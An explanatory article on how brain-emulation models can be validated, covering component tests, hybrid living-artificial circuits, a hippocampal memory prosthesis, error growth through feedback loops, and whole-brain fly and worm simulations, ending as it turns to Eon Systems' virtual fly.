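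This test is demanding because searching for the strongest predicted response tends to exploit a model's errors. A poor model would probably have produced images that were predicted to drive strong responses but did little in the mouse. However, the team chose neurons that responded reliably and that both models already predicted fairly well, so the success rate for an average neuron is likely to be lower.

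Wang and colleagues trained their network only on natural films, but it also made correct predictions for moving dots, flashing dots, still images and patterned noise. They also compared the predicted and real preferences of about 30,000 neurons in three mice. For the 43% of neurons most selective for the orientation of a pattern, the median error in the preferred angle was 7 degrees. For the top 11%, it was 4 degrees.

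There is some evidence that the network's parameters reflect biology as well as behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the parameters for each neuron to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to. They were right 32% of the time, against 9% by chance, although the network was trained without anatomical data. This result connects function to structure, but the network has no synapses or ion channels to compare with the mouse's.

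Changing the picture on a screen affects the eye, the thalamus and the cortex at once, so an experimenter has to activate a component's neurons directly to test the connections inside it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that methods such as optogenetics now support proposals to work out how every neuron in a small nervous system, such as the worm's, responds to its inputs. The worm has 90,902 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, and the signal atlas by Randi and colleagues covered about a quarter of them.

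Even a complete atlas of pairwise responses would not show how neurons respond to combinations of inputs. If an experimenter activated one neuron every 30 seconds, activating all 302 in turn would take about two and a half hours. Activating two neurons at a time, covering every pair, would take 45,451 trials, or almost 16 days without a break. Researchers would have to spread the work over many worms and assume that their nervous systems are similar enough to combine the results, or test only the combinations on which competing models disagree.

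### Connecting a model to living neurons

In a substitution test, the model receives signals from living tissue and sends signals back, so any error in its output affects what it receives next.

The standard method for single neurons is the dynamic clamp. An electrode inside a living cell measures its voltage V, and a computer calculates the current that a simulated synapse would produce at that voltage:

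I = g(t) (V − E)

Here g is the simulated synapse's conductance and E is the voltage it pulls the cell towards. The computer injects the current through an electrode and repeats the calculation. The system in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* does this 10,000 times a second. If the simulated synapse belongs to a model neuron that the living cell's spikes also drive, the model neuron and the living cell form a hybrid circuit.

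Researchers have built such circuits since the early 1990s, partly to validate model neurons against real ones, according to *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*. Because each living cell needs its own internal electrode, dynamic clamp experiments have been limited to one or a few living neurons. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* that experimenters also have to rescale the voltage signals in both directions, because model neurons' signals usually differ from living ones' in timescale and size. Doing this by hand uses up time in which the tissue may deteriorate.

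The living half of the circuit can also change during the experiment. In the hybrid circuits of *Slow Noise*, the living neuron's rhythm drifted slowly, and its timing relative to the model neuron shifted gradually or jumped. An experimenter who saw only the jump might wrongly blame the model. An experimenter might also wrongly accept an inaccurate model neuron, because degeneracy can let the circuit keep its rhythm anyway.

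One experiment replaced a larger piece of nervous system. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017) describes how researchers kept lamprey brain tissue alive in a dish and connected it to a small wheeled robot, so that the tissue steered the robot and received signals back from it. They worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and hardware running those equations could then take the tissue's place. The paper warns that such equations may fit only the conditions the robot met, and may not reproduce abilities that the tissue had but never used.

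A substitute must also run as fast as the tissue it is connected to. In 2008, a supercomputer needed over an hour to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons. Hardware has since improved, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. For small components, speed is therefore less of a problem than getting signals into and out of the tissue.

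### A memory prosthesis in the hippocampus

The best-known attempt to connect a circuit model to a human brain uses the model of CA3 and CA1 described above. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The researchers first recorded the patient's neurons during this task and fitted the model to those recordings. In a later session, the model calculated a pattern of CA1 activity from the live CA3 signals, and electrodes stimulated CA1 with that pattern while the patient looked at the image.

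Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports on eight patients, whose memory improved by 37% on the basic task and by 35% when they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later. These are relative improvements, so a patient who went from 60% correct to 81% would count as improving by 35%.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports on a larger group of 25 patients, 24 of whom received stimulation. Some received patterns that the model calculated in real time. Others received a fixed pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools, which a second model derived from their earlier recordings. Four patients received both. For comparison, the team used random patterns with the first method and patterns for the wrong category with the second.

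| Method and patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, impaired memory (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Real-time, normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed pattern, impaired memory (9) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed pattern, normal memory (10) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

The numbers are the average share of images that patients recognised correctly after a delay. The comparison with random patterns suggests that the benefit came from the pattern of stimulation and not from electricity alone. Wicks, Witcher and colleagues also note in *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis* that fixed stimulation of the hippocampus has impaired memory in several studies.

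The results for the fixed patterns are less convincing than the table suggests. Roeder and colleagues left out images of buildings because stimulation had consistently reduced memory for them, and argued that the category was badly designed. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) included buildings and reported on 14 patients, 12 of whom had also been in the earlier study. About half of the patients did better with stimulation and half did worse. Memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and declined significantly in five. With so few trials, each comparison had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect.

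Better memory shows that the real-time model is useful, but it is poor evidence that the model is faithful. A perfect copy of CA1 would do what the patient's own CA1 does, including when the patient forgets, so it should leave memory unchanged. The team instead built the model's patterns from trials the patient got right. If the team's explanation is correct, patients improved because the stimulation pushed CA1 towards its activity on successful trials.

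Experiments on rats also suggest that the benefit doesn't require a close copy of the individual's circuit. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers stimulated rats with patterns taken from other, trained rats, and the recipients' memory improved. The rats may encode the task in similar ways, in which case the model had captured a general feature of the rat hippocampus, but that is a much weaker claim than that it matched the recipient's own neurons.

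The electrodes also limit what the experiment can show, because current spreads from each one to many nearby cells. The device therefore cannot reproduce a pattern neuron by neuron, even if the model predicts it perfectly. The patients' own CA1 remained in place throughout, and Robert Hampson, who led the work, described the stimulation as a boost to natural memory, not a replacement for it. A better test of fidelity would silence the real CA1 output, replace it with the model's, and check whether memory and activity in the next region both stayed the same. For now, the replay test is better evidence about the model than the memory scores are.

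### Testing the method on artificial tissue

In all these tests, nobody knows the true circuit, so a modeller can compare only the outputs. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, plans to avoid this problem by creating virtual tissue. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a program that grows virtual neurons, connects them into a circuit that performs a known function, and produces the kind of data a microscope would collect from real tissue. Contestants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data. Because the organisers know every connection and parameter, they can score the reconstruction on its structure, its activity and whether it performs the function.

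The data sets become harder in stages, an approach borrowed from computer vision, where researchers have trained programs on simple images before more complicated ones. In its December newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) wrote that the launch was approaching and that no validated working model of any brain existed, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

A good score would validate the reconstruction method, at least for tissue like the artificial kind, but not a model of any real brain. The virtual tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers thought to include, so a method that succeeds on it could still fail on real tissue, where, for example, neuropeptides may carry signals between unconnected cells. A failure would be more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method with a mouse's cortex if it can't recover a simple circuit from clean data. Researchers could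 also cut a component out of the artificial tissue, test a reconstruction of it in isolation, and see how well the score predicts its accuracy in the complete circuit. They can't do this in a real brain because the correct answer is unknown.

### How much of the input can researchers record?

Most large components have far more inputs than anyone can record. The rat cortex model by Isbister and colleagues, for example, lacks roughly 25 billion synapses. If each fibre from outside made a thousand of them, 25 million fibres would cross the model's boundary.

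Recording methods are improving, but they trade off coverage against speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes can now follow several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers about a million neurons in mouse cortex and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it is too slow to separate individual spikes reliably. Voltage imaging can detect single spikes and has reached tens of thousands of neurons, but no method had yet recorded single spikes across a whole brain.

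A replay test may not need every input, however, because neurons often rise and fall together. Suppose a component receives a very large number of equally strong inputs, and any two of them have a correlation of r because of one shared fluctuation. Recording n of them predicts this share of the variation in the total:

share = n r / (n r + 1 − r)

If r is 0.01, 100 recorded inputs predict about half of the variation, and 1,000 predict 91%. This is an optimistic case, since real inputs share many different fluctuations and each neuron in the component receives its own selection of inputs. But it shows why a small sample could be enough to predict a region's overall activity but far too small to predict when each neuron will fire.

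Models might also fill in some of the missing inputs. *BrainWideBench*, a 2026 benchmark, includes tasks in which a program predicts the activity of some neurons or regions from that of others. If such predictions become accurate enough, a modeller could record some of a component's inputs and estimate the rest. The model that produces the estimates would also need validation, and its errors could be mistaken for errors in the component.

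For now, in-place tests are most practical where few connections cross the component's boundary or where the experimenter controls the input, as in the retina. A modeller can choose boundaries to make testing easier, for instance by treating two heavily connected areas as a single component if that leaves fewer inputs to record.

In-place tests also require living animals, which raises ethical concerns, and some of the most useful measurements destroy the tissue. In one mouse, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons and then sliced the same piece of cortex for electron microscopy. The 2026 study *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the model by Wang and colleagues to predict further properties of these neurons. Nobody can check those predictions in the original cells, but experimenters can look for the same properties in other mice.

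Testing across individuals is reasonable for whatever the animals have in common. The shared core that Wang and colleagues trained on eight mice worked well in new ones, so each new animal needed less recording time. But an emulation of a particular brain also has to reproduce what is unique to that brain, and testing this requires data from the same individual. In people, researchers can record single neurons only where doctors have a medical reason to implant electrodes, as they did in the hippocampus of the epilepsy patients.

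## If every component passes its test, will the assembled brain be right?

The assembled brain may not be right even if every component passes its test. If every region of a model is 5% too strong, the assembled brain may respond about 3% too strongly, or its activity may grow out of control. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly the regions excite one another. Under some conditions accurate parts guarantee an accurate whole, but nobody has shown that a brain meets those conditions.

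### How errors grow in a loop

Suppose region A excites region B, and B excites A in return. For each extra unit of input, A's output rises by a units and B's by b units. An outside signal u arrives at A together with whatever comes back from B. Once the activity has settled, A's total input x is

x = u + a b x, so x = u / (1 − L), where L = a b

L is the loop gain, the fraction of a signal that remains after one trip round the loop. If L is 0.5, a signal of 1 comes back as 0.5, then as 0.25 and so on, and the total is 2.

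If a modeller makes both regions 5% too strong, an error that many component tests would miss, the model's loop gain will be about 10% too high (1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.10).

| True loop gain | Model's loop gain | True response to an input of 1 | Model's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 2.6% too large |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2 | 2.23 | 11% too large |
| 0.9 | 0.992 | 10 | 129 | about 13 times the true response |
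| 0.95 | 1.05 | 20 | no limit | activity runs away |

A component error that is harmless at the top of the table is disastrous at the bottom. Real neurons can't fire infinitely fast, so a runaway model would get stuck at an unrealistic firing rate or in seizure-like bursts.

Errors can also build up without a loop. If a signal passes through 20 regions in a row and each amplifies it 5% too much, it comes out 2.65 times too large. If some regions amplify too much and others too little, much of the error cancels.

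A small error shared by all the components can do more damage than large random errors, which mostly cancel. For example, if a neuron has 10,000 equal inputs and the modeller gets each synapse's strength wrong by about 20%, independently of the others, the total is typically off by only 0.2%. But if every strength is 5% too high, the total is also 5% too high.

Models built from wiring diagrams are prone to errors shared across many connections. *Connectomes*, a 2026 article, explains that modellers infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from its predicted transmitter, and scale its strength from the number of synapses by an assumed rule. If the rule is wrong, it can shift many connections in the same direction. Isbister and colleagues did not refit synapses after matching them to pairs of cells, so they could not have corrected such a shift by adjusting the synapses of the assembled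 network.

### Feedback that reduces errors

Feedback can also oppose the signal that caused it. If a region amplifies its input A times and the rest of the loop subtracts the output from the input, then

y = A (u − y), so y = u × A / (1 + A)

With A = 9, the output is 0.9 for an input of 1. If the modeller makes A 5% too strong, the output becomes 0.904, an error of about 0.5%. Electronic engineers use negative feedback because it lets them build a precise amplifier from imprecise parts.

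This protection doesn't extend to the feedback path itself. If A is correct but the path that carries the output back is 5% too strong, the output falls to 0.861, which is 4.3% too low. The modeller also has to get the timing of the feedback right, because a correction that arrives late may push activity the wrong way and start an oscillation.

Cortex may have some protection of this kind. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* (2020) describes networks in which strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. In the simplest case, a group of inhibitory neurons receives excitation from outside, and its firing rate r settles where

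J₀ r₀ = J r, so r = J₀ r₀ / J

Here r₀ is the firing rate of the outside neurons, J₀ is the strength of their connections, and J is the strength of the inhibition within the group. A 5% error in J would change the average firing rate by about 5%. But a modeller could get the neurons' own response to current quite wrong and still get the average rate right, because that response does not appear in the equation. A correct average rate in the assembled network is therefore poor evidence that its neurons are correct.

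Neuroscientists disagree about how closely real cortex fits this description. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (2018) argues for a looser balance, in which the cancelling inputs are not much larger than the net input they leave. In that case, inhibition allows more of the neurons' shared fluctuations to persist.

### How close cortex is to running away

To know how accurate components must be, modellers need to know the loop gain of real tissue. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, estimated a similar quantity from recordings of monkey prefrontal cortex, cat visual cortex and rat hippocampus. Their m is the average number of further spikes that one extra spike triggers in the next 4 milliseconds. If A(t) is the number of spikes in one time step and h is the input from outside, then on average

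A(t+1) = m A(t) + h

The activity settles at h/(1 − m), which has the same form as the loop equation. The median estimate of m was 0.98, so these networks would amplify a small steady input about fifty times. If a model's m were 1% too high, the amplification would nearly double, to 98 times. If it were just over 2% too high, the activity would grow without limit.

Tests on single neurons would probably miss such an error. In Wilting and Priesemann's simulations, the intervals between a neuron's spikes looked almost the same whether m was 0 or 0.98. Their method compares the total spike count at one moment with the count k steps later. The relationship between the two counts weakens with k, in proportion to b mᵏ, and leaving neurons out of the recording changes b but not m. In the cat, about five of the 50 recorded neurons were enough for a consistent estimate of m. The predicted exponential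 decline appeared in 14 of the 21 recordings, so the method doesn't suit all of them.

Some tissue is much less sensitive to such errors. Wilting and Priesemann cite an experiment on layer 4 of the visual cortex in awake mice, where activity died away within about 12 milliseconds after the thalamus went silent. That corresponds to an m of 0.72 and an amplification of 3.6 times, so an m 5% too high would make the response only 15% too large. Under anaesthesia, the activity lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. The accuracy a component needs therefore depends on the region and the animal's state.

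In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026), Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues studied many patterns of activity at once instead of only the total. They estimated a number, R, for the visual cortex of mice. A network becomes unstable at R = 1. R was above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified and above 0.9 in 17%. R also changes with the state, because how strongly a neuron responds to the same input depends on how active the neuron is.

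R is not the same as the loop gain of total activity. Inhibition may hold the total steady while some other pattern, with certain neurons up and others down, is close to instability. Dahmen and colleagues derived a formula for the effective number of independent patterns D in a network of N neurons:

D / N = (1 − R²)²

At R = 0.9, D is 3.6% of N. If a model's R is 5% too high (0.945), D falls to 1.1% of N. The model would then have fewer than a third as many independent patterns as the original, even if every neuron fired at the right average rate.

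Wilting and Priesemann suspect that cortical networks regulate themselves to stay near m = 0.98. If so, a model that includes the regulating processes might correct some of its own errors. But because of degeneracy, it could reach the right gain with the wrong synapses and channels.

### When accurate parts guarantee an accurate whole

In 1966 the control theorist George Zames proved the small-gain theorem. If two components are each stable alone and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop they form is also stable. A component's gain is the largest ratio of output to input, over every input it might receive.

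The same reasoning can limit the error of an assembled model. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the most that each component's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest errors that the two component models make when they receive correct inputs. In the assembled model each component also receives the other's error, so the total errors d₁ and d₂ satisfy

d₁ ≤ ε₁ + γ₁ d₂ and d₂ ≤ ε₂ + γ₂ d₁

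As long as γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, it follows that

d₁ ≤ (ε₁ + γ₁ ε₂) / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

If both components are accurate to within 1 spike per second and both γs are 0.7, the assembled model is accurate to within about 3.3 spikes per second. If both γs are 0.95, it is accurate only to within 20 spikes per second, which would be useless for most cortical neurons.

When the gains are low enough, modellers can quantify the assembled brain's error without running it, but only if the component tests cover the inputs that the components will receive once they are connected. This answers the claim that such tests can't establish anything about the brain's fidelity.

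The theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary, however, because it doesn't distinguish feedback that adds from feedback that subtracts. The amplifier with A = 9 fails the condition, although its loop is stable and unusually accurate. Much of cortex would probably fail too, because its inhibition is strong. An assembled model that fails the condition may still be right, but the modeller needs some other argument to show it.

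Software engineers have a method for the other half of the problem, which is making sure that components stay within the range where someone has tested them. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each part behaves correctly as long as its inputs stay within stated limits, and that the other parts keep those inputs within the limits. For example:

- If B sends A between 0 and 20 spikes per second, A sends B between 5 and 15.
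- If A sends B between 5 and 15 spikes per second, B sends A between 0 and 20.

Each region's guarantee depends on the other's, but the reasoning isn't circular if both regions start within their limits and each output depends only on earlier inputs. Under those conditions, neither region can be the first to leave its limits. A faulty component therefore can't push its neighbours into untested conditions as long as its output stays within the agreed range.

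A programmer can sometimes prove that a component will work correctly for every possible input, but an experimenter can only test a sample. A component that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random trials in a row, and a rare failure might send the rest of the brain out of range.

### Measuring a brain's gains and limits

To use either method on a brain, researchers would need the range of inputs and neuromodulators that each component receives in a living animal. They would also need each component's gain for the kind of input change that affects it most, and the largest error of its model. The usual scores are a poor substitute because they mostly report average errors, or correlations that ignore the overall size of the response.

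Measuring gain requires stimulating the circuit and seeing how much its output changes, but the stimulation may alter the gain. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, found a similar trade-off in simulations of small brain circuits. Stimulation made the connections easier to identify but disrupted the circuit's own activity. The best amount of stimulation depended on how many of the neurons the experimenter could measure.

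Researchers would have to repeat the measurements in each of the animal's main states, because gain changes with activity. This is a lot of work, but they could start with the loops where errors grow fastest. Wilting and Priesemann's method could help find them, since it needs only a few neurons and no stimulation. If an assembled model had an m of 0.99 and the animal's was 0.95, the model would need fixing even if every component had passed.

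### Chaos and exact predictions

Some errors grow no matter how accurate the components are. Theorists predicted in 1988 that a network would switch from steady activity to chaos once the gain of its neurons passed a critical value (*Weight statistics controls dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, 2019).

Suppose chaos doubles the difference between a model and a brain every 20 milliseconds. If they start 0.1% apart, they will be about 100% apart after ten doublings, or 200 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only another 200 milliseconds.

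In a chaotic circuit, modellers therefore have to aim to match the statistics rather than the exact sequence of spikes. The statistics can still be quite specific. If a person recalls a certain name on seven attempts out of ten, an emulation should do so about as often, even though no two attempts involve the same spikes. The standard is again how much the brain varies from trial to trial.

Models of neural populations need to be tested on more than average activity. Bossard and colleagues rederived a set of equations for this activity and found that the original equation for fluctuations lacked a term as large as some of those it included. Adding the term changed the predicted fluctuations and the conditions for stability, but not the form of the equation for average activity, so nobody could have found the mistake by comparing averages alone. Later models had reused the faulty equation.

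A circuit can be more chaotic in isolation than it is in the brain. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced firing-rate networks* (2022) notes that a network that is chaotic without outside input may stop being chaotic when it receives input. An accurate emulation of a circuit might therefore diverge from the original when tested in isolation, yet follow it closely when given its normal inputs.

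Even without chaos, a perfect model can fail a test that leaves out its inputs. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva with 36 neural units that respond to moving patterns, so they could test the simulation's exact equations as a candidate model. With the visual input, the equations predicted the activity almost perfectly. Without it, the predicted activity died away, and the equations scored worse than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. Failing a test in isolation is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a component.

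### Fitting the network after joining it

Modellers can connect the components first and adjust them until the whole network matches recordings, instead of relying on separate tests. This works only if the recordings contain enough information to find the right parameters.

Results are encouraging when modellers know the wiring. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a real brain. They gave a "student" network the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input, then trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons.

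The student predicted the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance, but the prediction failed without the connectome. It worked for several teachers, including two with wiring from real flies, taken from the larva's movement circuit and the adult's system for tracking which way its head points. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had.

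If the same rule holds in mammals, recording a modest share of a large circuit might be enough. Dahmen and colleagues estimate that local circuits in mouse cortex have hundreds or more independent patterns, and modern electrodes can record several thousand neurons. But an emulation needs to be much more accurate than "well above chance". Also, only the neurons' parameters were unknown in the student, whereas a brain modeller doesn't know the form of the equations either.

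Inferring the wiring itself from activity is harder. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to find connections that don't exist. They simulated neurons in a ring and varied the strength of all the connections without changing their pattern (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). When the connections were strong, the network produced its own patterns of activity, and neurons with no direct link became so highly correlated that the methods wrongly inferred connections between them.

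The errors occur when the equations used for inference differ from those of the network, which is unavoidable with a real brain. Under ideal conditions, a method in *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. A mismatch isn't always harmful. In Simeon's simulations, a simple linear approximation recovered the connections better than a method that was given the neurons' true response.

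Das and Fiete suggest suppressing a network's activity to move it far from its usual state, and using the data from that period. With enough such data, they expect even simple correlation analysis to do better than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity.

Recordings can also leave the loop gain undetermined, which matters especially because loop gain controls how fast errors grow. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (2023) fitted a model to recordings from motor cortex. The model fit about equally well with strong connections between its neurons or with none, as long as the outside input changed to compensate.

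*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar ambiguity in two simulated memory circuits. One kept a signal going through feedback with a gain of exactly 1. The other passed the signal along a chain of activity patterns, none of which sustained itself. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons in each circuit matched the recordings very well, but both models appeared to use feedback, which was wrong for the chain.

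With feedback tuned to exactly 1, a slight error makes the memory fade or grow exponentially, while the chain tolerates errors in its connections much better. Anyone who relied on the fitted model of the chain when replacing or joining parts would badly misjudge how accurate those parts had to be.

Lueckmann and colleagues found a partial remedy in their simulated fish. An automated search wrote and improved thousands of lines of code for candidate models, using data from three kinds of visual motion. The most accurate models predicted new data from the same three kinds very well but failed on a fourth. When the search also had a map of which connections existed, it recovered whether each one excited or inhibited, and roughly how strongly, and the resulting model worked on the fourth kind too. The simulation had only 36 units and noise-free data, which made the problem far easier than a brain,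 but the result supports combining the wiring, the real inputs and a test under conditions not used in the fitting.

### How engineers test what they can't safely run

Nuclear engineers need computer programs that predict what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. They can't check these programs by causing such accidents in full-size power stations, so they use two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests examine one process, such as how quickly water cools a bundle of electrically heated rods. Integral-effects tests reproduce the whole cooling system at a smaller scale, so that its pumps, pipes and steam generators affect one another.

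Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for example, had the full height of a commercial reactor but only 1/48 of its volume, and used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. At the LOFT facility in Idaho, operators staged losses of coolant in a small working reactor between 1978 and 1985. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls for evidence from both kinds of test, because a program can model each process correctly and still mispredict how the processes interact.

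Shrinking a reactor distorts its behaviour, much as shrinking a cortical network changes its correlations. A small vessel loses heat faster, for instance, because it has more wall for each litre of water. Engineers deal with this by comparing facilities of different sizes and checking that the same program predicts the behaviour of all of them without new adjustments.

Aerospace engineers follow a similar progression. A 1998 guide from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics describes four tiers of validation: simple problems that involve one physical process, benchmark cases that combine a few, subsystems, and the complete system. Experiments on the simple problems are cheap and well measured. Few experiments are done on the complete system, and important quantities often go unrecorded. If a prediction fails for the complete system, results from the lower tiers help engineers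 find the fault.

These industries test components first, but they still require some tests of the parts working together. For brain emulation, a worm or larval fish brain might serve as a small-scale test of the whole. This is only loosely comparable to testing a small reactor, because water obeys the same equations there as in a large one, whereas a fish's neurons are not miniature versions of a person's. Engineers can also design a machine so that component tests better predict how the whole will behave, by keeping interactions weak and leaving wide safety margins. Brain modellers have to reproduce whatever gains the original brain has, even where slightly higher ones would cause runaway activity.

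## Does testing the whole brain remove the need to test its parts?

If modellers can't validate a circuit by itself, they could build the whole brain and test whether it behaves like the animal, but convincing behaviour doesn't prove that the parts are accurate. Modellers can already try this test with the fruit fly, because complete wiring diagrams exist for its brain and for the nerve cord that moves its legs and wings. Whole-brain fly models have made many correct predictions. But some simulated flies have behaved convincingly even though parts of their brains were badly wrong or didn't come from a fly.

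### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence for whole-brain testing comes from a model of the adult fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons, all of which obey the same two equations:

τₘ dv/dt = −v + g and τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is how far a neuron's voltage is above rest, and g is the input it is receiving. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. The neuron fires and resets when v reaches 7 millivolts. With the team's values of 20 milliseconds for τₘ and 5 milliseconds for τₛ, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

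The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275, setting it so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). The model's response to sugar is therefore weak evidence by itself, although it did depend on the wiring. MN9 responded in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

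A better test used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also did, though the model had predicted that they would not.

These results count towards the model's overall accuracy of 91%. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the neuron types tested with light don't affect the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have been correct for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%, compared with the model's 95%. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

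Some of those predictions would have been hard to guess. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would instead suppress proboscis extension, but only partly if the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch sensors connect directly to the same neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first would strongly activate it.

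Even so, Shiu and colleagues in effect tested the feeding circuit alone, though with the advantage of not having to decide its boundary in advance. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 of them, less than 1% of the brain. The rest supplied none of the background activity that a feeding circuit receives in a living fly.

A circuit that passes its test in a silent brain may fail when the rest of the brain is active. Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations to the connectome of a different fly, and strong sugar stimulation made MN9 fire at 1.9 spikes per second. When they also gave every neuron random input at 2 pulses per second, the response fell to 0.35 spikes per second and no longer passed their test. The response was already weak without this background input, since MN9 fires at about 93 spikes per second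 in the original model, as Muñoz Arias (2026) reports in *The cyborg fly*. A visual escape pathway kept working with the same background input.

The original model's errors also suggest that silent neurons are a problem. It did poorly with inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. It also failed on a neuron type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model has no neuropeptides, electrical synapses or internal states such as hunger.

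### Adding a body

A model of a brain in a body can be tested by comparing its behavior with the animal's. The worm *C. elegans* seems a good place to start because its nervous system is small. BAAIWorm connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body in fluid, and the simulated worm reportedly approached food along a realistic zigzag path.

*Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* describes a team's six-week attempt in 2025 to reproduce this result. After a lot of work they got the simulation running, but the virtual worm's distance from the food consistently differed from what they expected. They looked for the cause in the link between sensing and movement, particularly the calculation of how the food's concentration changes from place to place. One failed attempt doesn't refute the original result, since the new team may have set something up differently.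 But the worm's path alone couldn't show whether the problem was in the neurons, the body, the sensory input or the installation.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately wrong model by connecting a network based on the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly. One artificial neural network translated the fly body's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and another translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team kept the worm network fixed and trained only the two translators, using reinforcement learning that rewarded leg movements like a real fly's. The simulated fly walked realistically.

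A small example shows how a trained translator can do this. Suppose two neurons oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, so that one follows cos ωt and the other sin ωt. Any other regular wave of that frequency is a mixture of the two:

A cos(ωt − φ) = (A cos φ) cos ωt + (A sin φ) sin ωt

The translator can therefore time each of the six legs correctly by learning two numbers per leg. The legs would move the same way whether the two neurons came from a fly, a worm or a random network.

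The three eLife reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted stronger evidence. Brunton's team had suggested that a randomly connected network would work just as well as the worm's, but hadn't tried one. One reviewer asked them to test one, along with a shuffled connectome and simpler systems. Without those comparisons, they couldn't rule out that the worm's wiring was contributing something useful, since worms also move rhythmically. Reviewers also suspected that walking is an unusually easy test, and that getting a worm's connectome to navigate by sight would be harder.

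The third reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the beginning. They could not have learned this from the fly's walking. This one example shows that realistic behaviour doesn't validate a brain model when a flexible trained network sits between the brain and the body. It doesn't settle how much behaviour can show about a brain model when nothing has been trained.

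### Eon's virtual fly

The sphinx was partly a response to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that had announced an "uploaded" fly brain in March 2026. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, claimed that no earlier whole-brain emulation had linked sensing to movement in a complete loop. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

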